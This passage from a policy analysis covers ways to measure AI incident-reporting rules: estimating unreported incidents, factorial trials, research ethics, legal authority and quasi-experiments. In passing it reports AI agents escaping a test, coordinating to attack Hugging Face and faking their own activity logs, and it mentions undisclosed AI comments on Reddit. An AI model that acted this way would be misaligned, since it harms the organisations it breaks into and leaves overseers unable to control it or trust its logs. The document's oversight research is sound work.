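Together, the two lists contain 70 different incidents, so about 30 of the estimated 100 are on neither. Because the numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from roughly 76 to 121.

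That interval assumes that the search is equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. The search found 20 of the 40 reported incidents, or half. It also found 30 unreported ones, but the total they represent depends on how hard unreported incidents are to find:

| Chance that the search finds an unreported incident | Unreported incidents | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 70 |
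| 50%, the same as for reported incidents | 60 | 100 |
| 25% | 120 | 160 |
| 17% | 180 | 220 |

The estimate is 100 in every row because the lists are the same. The true total will usually be higher, because an incident that shuts down a customer's website is likely to be on both lists, while one that nobody noticed is likely to be on neither. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the searchers skip incidents they know a company has already reported.

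Matching the lists is another source of error. If reports are so vague that researchers recognise only 16 of the 20 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 125.

#### Why the bias does not cancel out in a trial

It is tempting to assume that any bias in the search will affect both groups equally and disappear from the comparison. It won't if the rule changes the capture rate. Take the firms from the start of this section, with the "before" figures as the control group and the "after" figures as the group under the rule. Suppose the search finds 40% of reported incidents but only 20% of unreported ones:

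| | Control group | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 70 |
| Reported | 20 | 35 |
| Found by the search, reported | 8 | 14 |
| Found by the search, unreported | 16 | 7 |
| Two-source estimate | 60 | 52.5 |

The rule reduced incidents by 30%, but the estimated reduction was only 12.5% because the search found 50% of incidents with the rule and 40% without it. If the rule had raised the share found to 50% without preventing any incidents, the same search would have produced an estimate of 25% more incidents.

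The best protection is to search a random sample thoroughly, as the hospital inspectors did. Researchers could randomly select 5% of a firm's AI agent sessions and examine each one for incidents. Every session would have the same chance of selection, whether or not the firm had reported anything about it, and the researchers could estimate the total number of incidents by multiplying their count by 20.

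This works only if the records are complete. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A firm that relies on such logs will miss the incident, and so will researchers who search them. A trial should also use a source outside the firm, such as the records of organisations whose systems the agents entered. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites members of the public as well as developers to report incidents confidentially, and reports from the public could be another source.

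### What counts as an incident

All of these methods require someone to decide first what to count. The Hugging Face attack, for example, grew out of an internal cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the internet. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and about 700 joined the attack.

California's reporting rule did not cover the first rogue AI attack to become public. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, reports that an official from the state's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The public learned of it from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company had given access.

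Nobody died or was injured in the attack, so it could have counted as a reportable incident only under SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers, which excludes tests. The exclusion makes sense for most tests, because developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and reporting every instance would be useless, but it makes much less sense once the agents have left the test and broken into another company.

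It then emerged that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. According to Pho, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. A register would have recorded all of these incidents if it covered any unauthorised entry by an AI system, but none if it used SB 53's definition. The count also depends on the unit, since the Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or 700.

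California's emergency services office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that relying on disclosure and reporting, rather than rigid technical requirements, leaves room for experimentation. Experience in hospitals also suggests that defining incidents broadly has drawbacks. Hospitals typically receive thousands of reports a year, many about similar, low-risk events. In earlier studies, only 32% to 65% of reports revealed a cause that someone could act on.

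Still, a definition that excludes a break-in by hundreds of AI agents is hard to defend as a way to learn about loss of control. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how to sort incoming reports as one of the main design choices. A trial could show how much useful information a broader definition adds and how much sorting it requires.

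### Designing a trial of AI incident reporting

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only about five to eight companies are large enough to fall under SB 53's heavier duties. A trial of reporting rules needs far more companies, so it should include firms that deploy AI agents, such as banks, retailers and hospitals. It should also count incidents common enough to compare between trial groups. These might include an agent entering a system without permission, revealing private data, deleting records or altering its own logs.

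The trial could vary four parts of the rule:

| Part of the rule | Version A | Version B | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | Firms with 72 hours claim to have discovered incidents later |
| Definition | Incidents that cause injury or financial loss | Also unauthorised access and near misses, including those that begin in tests | Many trivial reports |
| Penalties | Ordinary fines | No fine for an incident that the firm reports promptly and honestly | Firms take less care to prevent incidents |
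| Feedback | A receipt | The regulator's findings and similar cases from other firms, within 30 days | The regulator has less time for investigations |

This is a factorial trial with 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. With 960 firms, each combination would have 60 firms, and each of the four comparisons would be between 480 firms and the other 480.

Researchers would search a random sample of sessions at every firm to estimate the number of incidents, without knowing which trial group the firm was in or seeing its reports. The capture rate would be the share of those incidents that the firm had reported. As at Cedars-Sinai, researchers could also survey staff on whether they know what to report and what they expect to happen if they report it.

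#### Deadline

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The trial should keep the 24-hour limit in both groups so that the lottery never delays an urgent warning.

Reporting deadlines usually run from the date of discovery, and the firm decides that date. Suppose firms with a 72-hour deadline say they discovered an incident 12 days after it happened and report it three days later. Firms with a 15-day deadline say they discovered theirs after four days and report it ten days later. Measured from discovery, the first group appears to be a week faster, but its reports arrive 15 days after the incident and the other group's arrive after 14. Researchers should measure the delay from the time of the incident recorded in the logs.

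Researchers should also use the same list of facts to check what each firm has told the regulator by 72 hours, 15 days and 30 days after the incident. Based on the dispenser pilot, they could also interview a random sample of the people who filed reports, since a written report may leave out most of the causes whatever the deadline.

#### Definition

Firms under different definitions have different duties, so the researchers need one definition of their own for every group. The choice of measure then matters a good deal, as these invented figures show:

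| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents by the researchers' definition | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents the firms must report | 20 | 80 |
| Incidents they report | 15 | 40 |
| Share of required reports they make | 75% | 50% |
| Share of all incidents they report | 15% | 40% |

Firms comply better under the narrow definition, but the regulator hears about far fewer incidents. An agency that judged the rule by compliance would pick the narrow definition, even though compliance tends to rise whenever a rule requires less. The share of all incidents that firms report is the better measure here. The regulator should also record how many of the 25 extra reports led it to act, because if none did, the broad definition has only created paperwork.

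#### Protection from penalties

Hospital nurses often say they fear punishment for reporting. Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, since a report can help a regulator prove that they broke some other rule.

Protection should raise the share of incidents that are reported, but it might also make firms less careful. Suppose the share doubles from 20% to 40% while incidents rise from 100 to 110. The regulator would then receive 44 reports instead of 20. Whether this is worth the ten additional incidents depends on how many future incidents the extra reports prevent. A regulator that had only the reports could not tell that incidents had risen.

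The protection should not cover firms that conceal an incident, and victims should keep their right to compensation. Researchers should promise not to share what they find in the logs for use in imposing fines, or firms in both groups may restrict access. The regulator should carry out its normal inspections in both groups. If firms think nobody will discover an unreported incident, the trial will show how they behave under a rule without enforcement.

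#### Feedback

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records laws, and the state publishes only a yearly anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Confidentiality may encourage firms to report, but it also means other firms learn little from an incident, even after the summary appears.

In the trial, half the firms would receive findings on each of their reports and a description of similar cases. The regulator would still send every firm urgent warnings about dangerous flaws. If feedback makes people more willing to report, the capture rate should rise over time, and a short trial could easily miss the benefit. Researchers should therefore compare the first six months with the second.

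#### What 960 firms could detect

Suppose the search finds an average of one incident per control firm. With 480 firms in each group, the trial would have at least 80% power to detect a rise in the capture rate from 20% to 30%, even if incidents at the same firm had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3. It could also detect a 20% fall in the number of incidents, as long as the firms' underlying rates did not vary by much more than half the average. If the search finds fewer incidents, researchers can examine more sessions, which is cheaper than recruiting more firms.

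The trial would be much worse at showing how the parts of the rule work together. For instance, protection from fines may matter more under the broad definition, because firms then have more to admit. The best versions of each part might also form a combination that only 60 firms have tried. Before adopting that combination nationally, the regulator should at least check that those 60 firms did not do clearly worse than expected from the parts' separate effects.

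#### Benefits outside the reporting firm

A reporting rule may mostly benefit firms other than the one that reports. If a bank reports that an AI agent found a way round a common security tool, the regulator can warn every firm that uses the tool. Incidents then become less frequent in all 16 groups, so comparing the groups shows no benefit from the rule.

For this reason, a trial that finds no difference in the number of incidents would be weak evidence against a reporting rule. Fairer tests are the capture rate, the speed and content of reports, and the number of warnings that reports made possible. For each warning, the regulator could ask firms whether they had the flaw and whether they fixed it. If 40 reports led to three warnings and 200 firms made repairs, the rule had a benefit that a comparison of incident rates would miss. Some of those firms would have found the flaw anyway, so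 200 is an upper limit on the repairs that the rule caused. For less urgent flaws, researchers could get a better estimate by first warning a random half of the firms, then counting how many of the others made the repair before their own warning arrived.

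## Ethical and legal limits on random assignment

A trial of reporting rules like this one would randomly assign different duties to competing firms. Researchers would also read records of what AI agents did for customers who had never heard of the trial. Medicine has long-standing ethical rules for experiments on people, but they were written mostly for patients who can refuse a treatment, whereas a bank's customers cannot refuse the reporting deadline assigned to their bank.

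The closest guidance is *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012). Its 15 recommendations cover trials that assign whole hospitals, schools or towns, where people often cannot avoid the measure being tested. According to *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, it is still the only international ethics guidance written specifically for cluster trials.

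### Real uncertainty between the options

Equipoise is genuine uncertainty among the relevant experts about which option is better. Individual experts may be sure of their own view, as long as the field is divided. For questions of health policy, Weijer and colleagues count policymakers and analysts as the relevant experts.

The choice between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline passes this test easily. Outside testing before release probably passes too, since nobody knows how many dangers outside testers catch that developers would miss. It is harder to say whose doubts should count. Many of the most knowledgeable AI safety experts work for companies that a rule would bind, so a trial's planners should also ask experts who have nothing to lose from the rule.

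The Ottawa Statement adds that a trial must not deprive its control group of an effective programme it would otherwise have had, and that promising to provide the programme later does not justify this. A stepped rollout is therefore not justified merely because every firm eventually comes under the rule. If a state has 80 firms to inspect but only enough inspectors for 20 a quarter, choosing the order by lottery deprives nobody, but a state that could inspect all 80 at once would need a better reason than eventual coverage to make 60 of them wait.

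It also makes relaxing a rule harder to justify than adding one. A trial that exempted some developers from Illinois's audits would take away a protection the public was due to receive, whereas a trial of stricter audits would leave everyone with at least the legal minimum.

### Who has to consent

Under the Ottawa Statement, researchers need informed consent from every participant unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee may do so only if the study would not be feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. The head of an organisation can allow it to join a trial but cannot consent on behalf of the people in it.

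Much therefore depends on who counts as a participant. The definition covers people who are meant to receive the measure, people whose surroundings the trial deliberately changes, people whom researchers interview, and people whose identifiable private data they collect. For a trial of AI incident reporting, this would work out roughly as follows:

| Person | Participant? | What researchers need |
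|---|---|---|
| Engineer who must meet the new deadline | Probably | Consent or a waiver |
| Engineer who answers a survey | Yes | Consent |
| Customer whose identifiable session a researcher reads | Yes | Consent or a waiver |
| Customer whose session reaches researchers in anonymous form | No | Nothing |
| Stranger whose account an AI agent breaks into | Usually not | Nothing |

A firm must meet a legal deadline whether or not its engineers agree, so asking for their consent would be a formality and waiving it would be more honest. For customers, the easiest solution is for the firm to remove names and other identifying details before researchers see a session. These definitions give almost no protection to strangers, although AI safety rules exist largely for their sake.

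#### The dispute over residents' hours

The two American trials of doctors' working hours, FIRST and iCOMPARE, caused a public argument about consent. In November 2015, the advocacy group Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association demanded that the accreditor withdraw the waivers that allowed longer shifts. They also complained to the federal Office for Human Research Protections.

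Public Citizen's *Letter to OHRP Regarding the FIRST Trial* (2015) accused the investigators of failing to get consent from residents or patients. The critics also disputed that there was equipoise. Public Citizen's *Letter to ACGME Regarding the iCOMPARE and FIRST Trials* (2015) argued that the accreditor had adopted the 2011 limits because of "clear evidence of risk to resident physicians", so the trials were removing a known protection. Two residents in iCOMPARE wrote in the Washington Post that nobody had asked them or their patients for consent.

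The ethics office at Northwestern University, which led FIRST, had decided that the trial was not research on human subjects. Defenders of the trials also argued that experts did not know which schedule was safer for patients. Shorter shifts meant more handovers, and senior residents already worked the longer shifts. KevinMD's *Why a study of medical resident hours was unethical* (2016) quotes one defence of iCOMPARE, that its patient data came from Medicare claims and required nothing of the patients. The article replies that patients are still subjects if the study measures what happens to them when their doctors are short of sleep.

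The accreditor refused to stop the trials, and the federal office said it was reviewing the allegations, according to *Accreditor refuses demands to stop controversial work trials*. Public Citizen later complained that the office had neither halted iCOMPARE nor opened a formal investigation. The accreditor's refusal and the office's inaction let the trials continue, but neither was a ruling that they were ethical.

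The Ottawa Statement partly supports each side on whether patients count as participants. It does not count them as participants merely because their doctor is in a trial, since the doctor must still act in their interests. But that reasoning suits a trial of a training course better than a trial of shift length, because an exhausted doctor who is trying to act in a patient's interests can still make a mistake.

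The critics' case is stronger for the residents. The trials changed their hours, and few could leave a training programme to avoid a longer shift. A 28-hour shift followed by a drive home is hard to describe as minimal risk. The investigators could at least have put up notices for patients, which the Ottawa Statement suggests as a courtesy when a committee has waived consent. In a national poll that Public Citizen sent to the federal office, most adults said they would want to know if their hospital was in the group with longer shifts.

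#### AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went further and deceived their participants as well as not asking for their consent. To test how well AI could persuade people, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments were posted between November 2024 and March 2025. For some replies, a model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. Some accounts claimed to be people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor.

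The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers told the moderators about the test only after finishing it. They said that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it.

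Advance warning might well have changed how people responded, but a waiver of consent also requires minimal risk, and lying about sexual violence to people discussing personal beliefs poses more than minimal risk. Volunteers could instead have agreed to debate a mixture of people and AI systems without knowing which was which. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members.

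A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. Reddit threatened legal action over the secret experiment, and the researchers then decided not to publish. A regulator that concealed a trial from the public would also risk being unable to publish its results.

### Fair selection and people outside the trial

A lottery is a fair way to share out something scarce, such as streptomycin in Britain or Medicaid places in Oregon, but people who lose may still resent it. In trials of cash payments in Kenya and South Africa, some members of the control groups thought the random division was unfair, according to *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation*. Equally poor households had been treated differently purely by chance.

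When a safety rule is assigned by lottery, the firms selected usually bear the costs. If outside testing costs $200,000 per product, a small firm might lose customers to a rival that was not selected. The government can reduce the unfairness by paying for the tests, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Every eligible firm should also be in the draw, because exempting the companies with the best lobbyists would be unfair to the rest, and the trial's results would not apply to the companies that matter most.

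Neither measure helps people outside the firms. Suppose a safeguard prevents one serious data breach per 100 firms a year, and each breach harms 5,000 people. With 100 firms in the control group, about 5,000 people a year would suffer harm that the safeguard would have prevented. These people did not join the trial, and most would never learn that it had affected them. The planners should publish such an estimate before the draw, using pessimistic assumptions about what the safeguard prevents. If they would not want to defend it publicly, they should change the design.

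### When to stop early

A trial can lose equipoise partway through, so an independent board should look at the results at planned intervals and have the power to end the trial. Repeated looks raise the chance of wrongly finding an effect, to about 14% with five equally spaced looks at the usual 5% threshold. A common remedy is to stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001.

Suppose two groups of 100 firms have had 20 and 8 incidents by the first interim review. If the rule had no effect and the incidents were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.6% of the time, so the trial should continue. If the totals at the next review are 35 and 11, that probability is about 0.05%, and the board should stop the trial and recommend the better rule for everyone.

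The board should need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and a single severe accident may be enough. It also needs incident counts that do not come from the firms. Otherwise, it might halt a trial because a good rule had led firms to report more incidents.

Stopping rules help only with harms common enough to show up in time. If a trial could contribute to a disaster that happens once or not at all, the board will have nothing to act on beforehand.

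### Why people object to experiments

Some of the anger at the working-hours trials may have come from a dislike of experiments in general. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), 5,873 people across 16 studies judged hypothetical decisions. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had it printed on every doctor's badge, some that the director put it on a poster in every treatment room, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

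One reason people gave was the lack of consent. In the four studies where the researchers analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that patients had not agreed to it or heard about it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that the statistics were misleading because each participant had judged only one decision. If one person dislikes badges and another dislikes posters, both may object to an experiment that includes the two, even if neither minds experiments. For example, in a scenario about driverless cars, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment. If no one disliked both policies, up to 30.5% could have objected to the experiment only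 because they disliked one of its policies. They tested seven of the nine scenarios and reported that a corrected analysis removed the effect in all seven.

The original team responded by having the same people judge both policies and the experiment comparing them. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people still objected to experiments comparing policies they approved of. This answers the statistical criticism, at least for the scenarios the team used.

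But the effect may depend on those scenarios. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. One exactly repeated an original study and found the same dislike of experiments. The other six, which used different wording, more ways to respond and participants from several Western countries, found no general dislike. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the six studies had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which change mattered, and that some of their measures did show the effect.

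People sometimes object to a fair comparison of two acceptable policies, but a government cannot assume that they will. Politicians' expectations may matter as much as public opinion. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that, according to Norwegian agencies, it was easier to introduce an untested programme on a large scale than to phase it in so that someone could study it. Policymakers wanted to show that they were acting and worried that the public would not accept random assignment. Before dropping a trial, an AI regulator could cheaply check whether the public would accept it by surveying people about that specific trial, with a plain description of what each group would get.

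### Legal authority to treat firms differently

Companies can volunteer for a trial, but a government needs legal authority to impose a duty on some firms but not their competitors. A failed US trial of stock exchange fees shows that this authority may have to be quite specific.

#### The stock exchange case

American exchanges may charge brokers a fee for each share traded, and many use the money to pay rebates to other brokers for bringing in orders. Critics say this tempts brokers to send orders wherever the rebate is highest, even if their customers would get a better deal elsewhere. In December 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a trial to test this claim. It would randomly assign 730 stocks to a lower cap on fees, $0.0010 per share instead of $0.0030, and another 730 to a ban on rebates. Other stocks would stay under the old rules. The trial would last a year,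 with the option of a second.

The exchanges sued and won in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, where Edwards (2020) wrote for the court that the SEC's general power to make rules did not allow it to impose costly and unequal requirements merely to collect data. The agency had not said what problem it was trying to solve or what it might do with the results. It had deliberately stayed neutral in the debate about fees, which most scientists would consider good practice.

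In a concurring opinion, Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed with the D.C. Circuit's result but thought the case was closer. She wrote that the SEC clearly may run pilots, and cited a trading firm's count of 17 already pending. But she found that the SEC had not stated what problem it suspected, how this pilot would test for it, or what steps it might take if the data confirmed it. She pointed out that an agency can state a hypothesis without having made up its mind.

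The SEC then began a new rulemaking in 2022 without a pilot (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The court upheld the resulting rule in October 2025. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Decision Reaffirms SEC Authority Post-Loper Bright*, the court found that the agency had reasonably justified a cap of $0.0010. The SEC could therefore apply this cap to the whole market, although the court had earlier stopped it from testing the cap on 730 stocks.

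An AI regulator could meet Pillard's three conditions by writing the kind of decision plan that a good trial needs anyway. Explicit permission from the legislature would still be safer. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a vague grant of power is now a weaker basis for a trial than it was in 2018. Medicare's trial of hospital payments had firmer support from the law that set up its Innovation Center.

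#### Equal treatment and time limits

Legislatures also have to respect constitutional rules on equal treatment, but courts have often tolerated experiments. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a US appeals court let New York test work requirements for welfare recipients in only some districts, because finding out how to improve the system was a legitimate purpose. In the *Arcelor* case (2008), the EU's Court of Justice let lawmakers start emissions trading with steel and leave out chemicals and aluminium, partly because the scheme was new and complex, but it required objective criteria for the choice. A lottery is impartial, but it deliberately treats similar firms differently, so EU lawmakers would need to explain why the trial could not work without one.

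A fixed end date makes unequal treatment easier to defend. France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental laws with a limited purpose and duration. In Finland, a special act of parliament made participation in the 2017–2018 basic income trial compulsory for 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. An AI law could specify the two versions of a duty, which firms would be randomly assigned to them, and the date on which every firm returns to a common rule.

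Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (*Randomizing Law*, 2011) want such trials to become routine. They propose eventually requiring agencies to publish a "randomization impact statement" justifying their decisions to implement policies. They also suggest making part of a law depend on the result of a trial. Politicians who disagree about whether a rule works could then vote for the same bill, because each side would expect the trial to prove it right.

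This could help with a dispute about reporting deadlines, where both sides want useful reports, but it would help less with a dispute about values. A legislator who thinks the state should not regulate AI at all has little reason to accept a trial, whatever its results.

#### Rules for research on people

Research that the US federal government conducts or funds must generally follow the Common Rule, regulations that normally require ethics review and consent. These regulations exempt federal research and demonstration projects on public benefit or service programmes if the agency lists the project publicly before it begins. A test of Medicare payments fits this description. A trial of a safety duty on private AI developers probably does not, although a federally supported trial of how AI handles benefit claims might. The exemption only removes requirements on the research and gives an agency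 no power over firms.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, in real-world conditions before they go on sale and without joining a regulatory sandbox. The company needs a plan approved by the national authority and may test for up to six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. Its staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent from participants, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent only if asking for it would defeat the test and the test does the person no harm.

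In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Either way, the article covers tests of products. It would apply if a trial of a rule involved testing unreleased systems on the public, but it does not authorise a government to assign legal duties at random.

### Judging three AI trials

**A trial of reporting deadlines is acceptable.** A legislature authorises a two-year trial that randomly assigns 960 firms using AI agents to report incidents within either 72 hours or 15 days. Experts do not know which deadline produces more useful reports. Every firm above a certain size enters the draw, and the difference in cost is small. Firms remove customers' names before researchers search the sessions, and engineers can decline the survey. To protect outsiders, both groups keep the 24-hour limit for imminent dangers.

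The earlier trial of **human checks on benefit claims** is acceptable with changes. Caseworkers in 30 of 60 cities re-examine every refusal that an AI system recommends. The result is uncertain, because busy caseworkers may approve whatever the system recommends. But the researchers will check 200 claims in each city, and if 10% of decisions are wrong without the new check and 7% with it, they will find about 1,020 mistakes, some of which will be leaving people without money they are owed.

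The plan therefore needs a duty to correct every mistake the researchers find. This does not distort the measurement, because the researchers count each mistake before it is corrected. Claimants in all 60 cities should also be told about the trial and be able to ask for a human review. Those reviews will make the two groups slightly more alike, but it is reasonable to accept that so claimants have this option.

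The reverse trial, in which 30 cities stop an existing check, would be much harder to defend. By the earlier calculation, it would need more than 111 cities per group to rule out a one-point rise in errors. With only 60 cities in total, it would remove a protection from claimants and still be too small to rule out that rise.

Some AI models could help a user make a biological weapon, and developers add filters that block such requests. A government that wants to know whether the filters prevent attacks might propose releasing 30 models with them and 30 without. This trial should not run, even though it might pass the test of equipoise, since experts disagree about how easily a determined user can get round a filter.

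Randomly assigning 30 of 60 AI models to be released without safety filters would be unethical because it could harm people outside the trial. If each unfiltered release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that a filter would have prevented, and such an attack killed 10,000 people, the control group would cause 300 deaths on average (30 × 0.001 × 10,000). There would also be a 97% chance of no such attack, in which case researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the filters work. A monitoring board could not stop the harm in time, and neither the developers nor their customers can consent on behalf of the victims. Researchers could instead keep the filters on all 60 models and randomly choose which ones a second outside team tries to break before release.

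## Comparisons to use when rules cannot be randomised

A trial of biological weapon filters would be unethical, but many other trials of frontier AI rules would fail for practical reasons. There are about ten large developers, too few to split into two useful groups. Each sells the same models in every state and most countries, so randomising by region would compare places that use the same models. The harms that worry legislators most are too rare for a trial to measure. Harms can also cross borders, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can hijack a website in Germany.

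When a rule cannot be randomised, researchers can use quasi-experiments, which rely on dates, thresholds or borders instead of random assignment, so each method needs an assumption about what would have happened without the rule. That assumption is easiest to defend when there are long records for many similar organisations. Firms that use AI sometimes meet this condition, but frontier developers almost never do.

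### Comparing changes in two groups

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed. Suppose a rule covers some AI companies and not others:

| Published safety tests per company | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Other companies | 8 | 12 | +4 |

estimated effect = (16 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 2

The groups can start at different levels. The method assumes only that they would have changed by the same amount without the rule, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

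Even in this small example, the assumption can be read in two ways. The number of tests at the other companies rose by four, which was also a 50% increase. If testing at the covered companies would have grown by the same percentage, they would have reached 15 tests without the rule, and its effect is one test instead of two. Earlier data can help to choose between these readings. They can also show whether the covered companies were already pulling ahead by two tests a year, in which case the rule probably did nothing.

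The outcome needs care too. A rule that makes companies publish tests they were already running would raise the count without adding any testing.

Spillovers can also make comparisons misleading. Project Glasswing, for example, gave software vendors AI that could search their code for security flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that outside researchers who had worked only on those vendors' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. Their total output still rose slightly because they moved to other vendors' code, though the evidence for that rise is weak. Using the other vendors' code as an untouched control group would therefore be a mistake, since the project had changed how many people were searching it.

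The method is more likely to work when a rule covers many small units. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, has required creators to disclose their use of AI since 29 August 2023. *How to Disclose?* (2026) matched projects that disclosed AI with similar ones that did not, and found that the disclosing projects did significantly worse after the rule began. The study assumes that creators told the truth, and argues that any who hid their AI use would only make the estimated effect too small. That is right if the creators who hide AI use resemble those who admit it. But if creators with stronger projects are more likely to hide it, the comparison group contains projects that were already stronger, and the estimate is too large.

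#### Why the state laws make a poor natural experiment

California's law took effect a year before New York's and Illinois's. Economists often use gaps like this, treating states without a law yet as a control group for states with one. That comparison is less reliable here because the same companies operate in all three states.

Suppose California's law leads developers to make their models safer, and incidents fall from 12 to 9 per million users. The same models serve New York, so incidents fall from 12 to 9 there too:

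| Incidents per million users | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, law from 2026 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| New York, law from 2027 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

The real effect is a fall of a quarter, but difference-in-differences gives an estimate of zero in 2026, when only California has a law, and again in 2027, when New York's law begins.

The laws are also too similar to compare usefully with one another. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the convergence between the two states overwhelming. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (MultiState) describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three laws as nearly identical.

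The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. From 2027, a single incident could produce reports under both deadlines, but a company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to wait another 12 days before sending it to California. It may be better to compare California's reports from 2026 with those from 2027, although there may be only a handful of each.

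Even these contrasts may not last. All three laws let developers meet some duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If the federal government adopts one, companies could follow the same rule everywhere. Michigan and Massachusetts also have similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts as signs of an emerging consensus. If those bills pass, there will be fewer states without a law to use for comparison.

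State laws are much more useful for rules that bind local organisations. If one state required its hospitals to check AI-written prescriptions, hospitals in other states could carry on as before. Researchers would still have to choose the control group carefully. Suppose the rule prevents two errors per hospital in its first year and four in its second, and that nothing else changes:

| Errors per hospital | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
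|---|---|---|---|
| State A, rule from 2027 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| State B, rule from 2028 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Comparing the change in errors in the two states from 2026 to 2027 gives the correct first-year effect of −2. From 2027 to 2028, errors fall by two in both states, so using State A as the control for State B gives an estimate of zero. A common form of regression averages the correct estimate with the wrong one. Researchers can avoid this by using as controls only states that have not yet adopted the rule.

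### Comparing firms on either side of a threshold

Many rules apply only above a certain size or age. Americans, for example, generally become eligible for Medicare at 65. The economists David Card, Carlos Dobkin and Nicole Maestas compared emergency patients just under and just over that age in Californian hospitals. The two groups should be much alike, because their ages are so close and patients cannot change their age to qualify. Deaths within seven days dropped by almost one percentage point at 65, or about a fifth.

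For an AI rule that covered firms with 250 or more employees, researchers using regression discontinuity would plot incidents against firm size, fit one line to the firms below 250 and another to the rest, and measure the gap between the lines at 250. If the line for smaller firms reached nine incidents at that point and the line for larger firms started at seven, the estimated effect of the rule would be −2 incidents.

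Comparing firms just above and just below a threshold assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there and that firms do not arrange to fall on one side of it. French labour law adds several duties at 50 employees, and France has unusually many firms with 49. An AI rule might produce the same pattern, and a cluster of firms just below the threshold would suggest that the two sides are no longer comparable.

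Too few companies are near the thresholds in the state AI laws, $500 million in yearly revenue and 10^26 training operations, to compare those on either side. A successful AI company also crosses the revenue threshold too quickly to study. If its revenue grows fourfold in a year, it spends less than two months between $450 million and $550 million.

Companies can more easily stay under the computing threshold, for instance by stopping a training run just short of it. SB 53 makes this harder by counting the computing used in later fine-tuning, but outsiders may be unable to verify the total.

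California requires frontier developers both above and below the $500 million revenue threshold to report critical safety incidents. Comparing the two groups could therefore test only the extra duties of large developers, such as publishing a safety framework. The comparison would also combine the effects of all three states' laws, because they use the same threshold.

A threshold would be more informative in a law for businesses that use AI. Thousands of firms have between 200 and 300 employees, and few would dismiss staff to avoid an incident report. The result would apply best to firms of about that size and might not hold for a bank with 100,000 employees.

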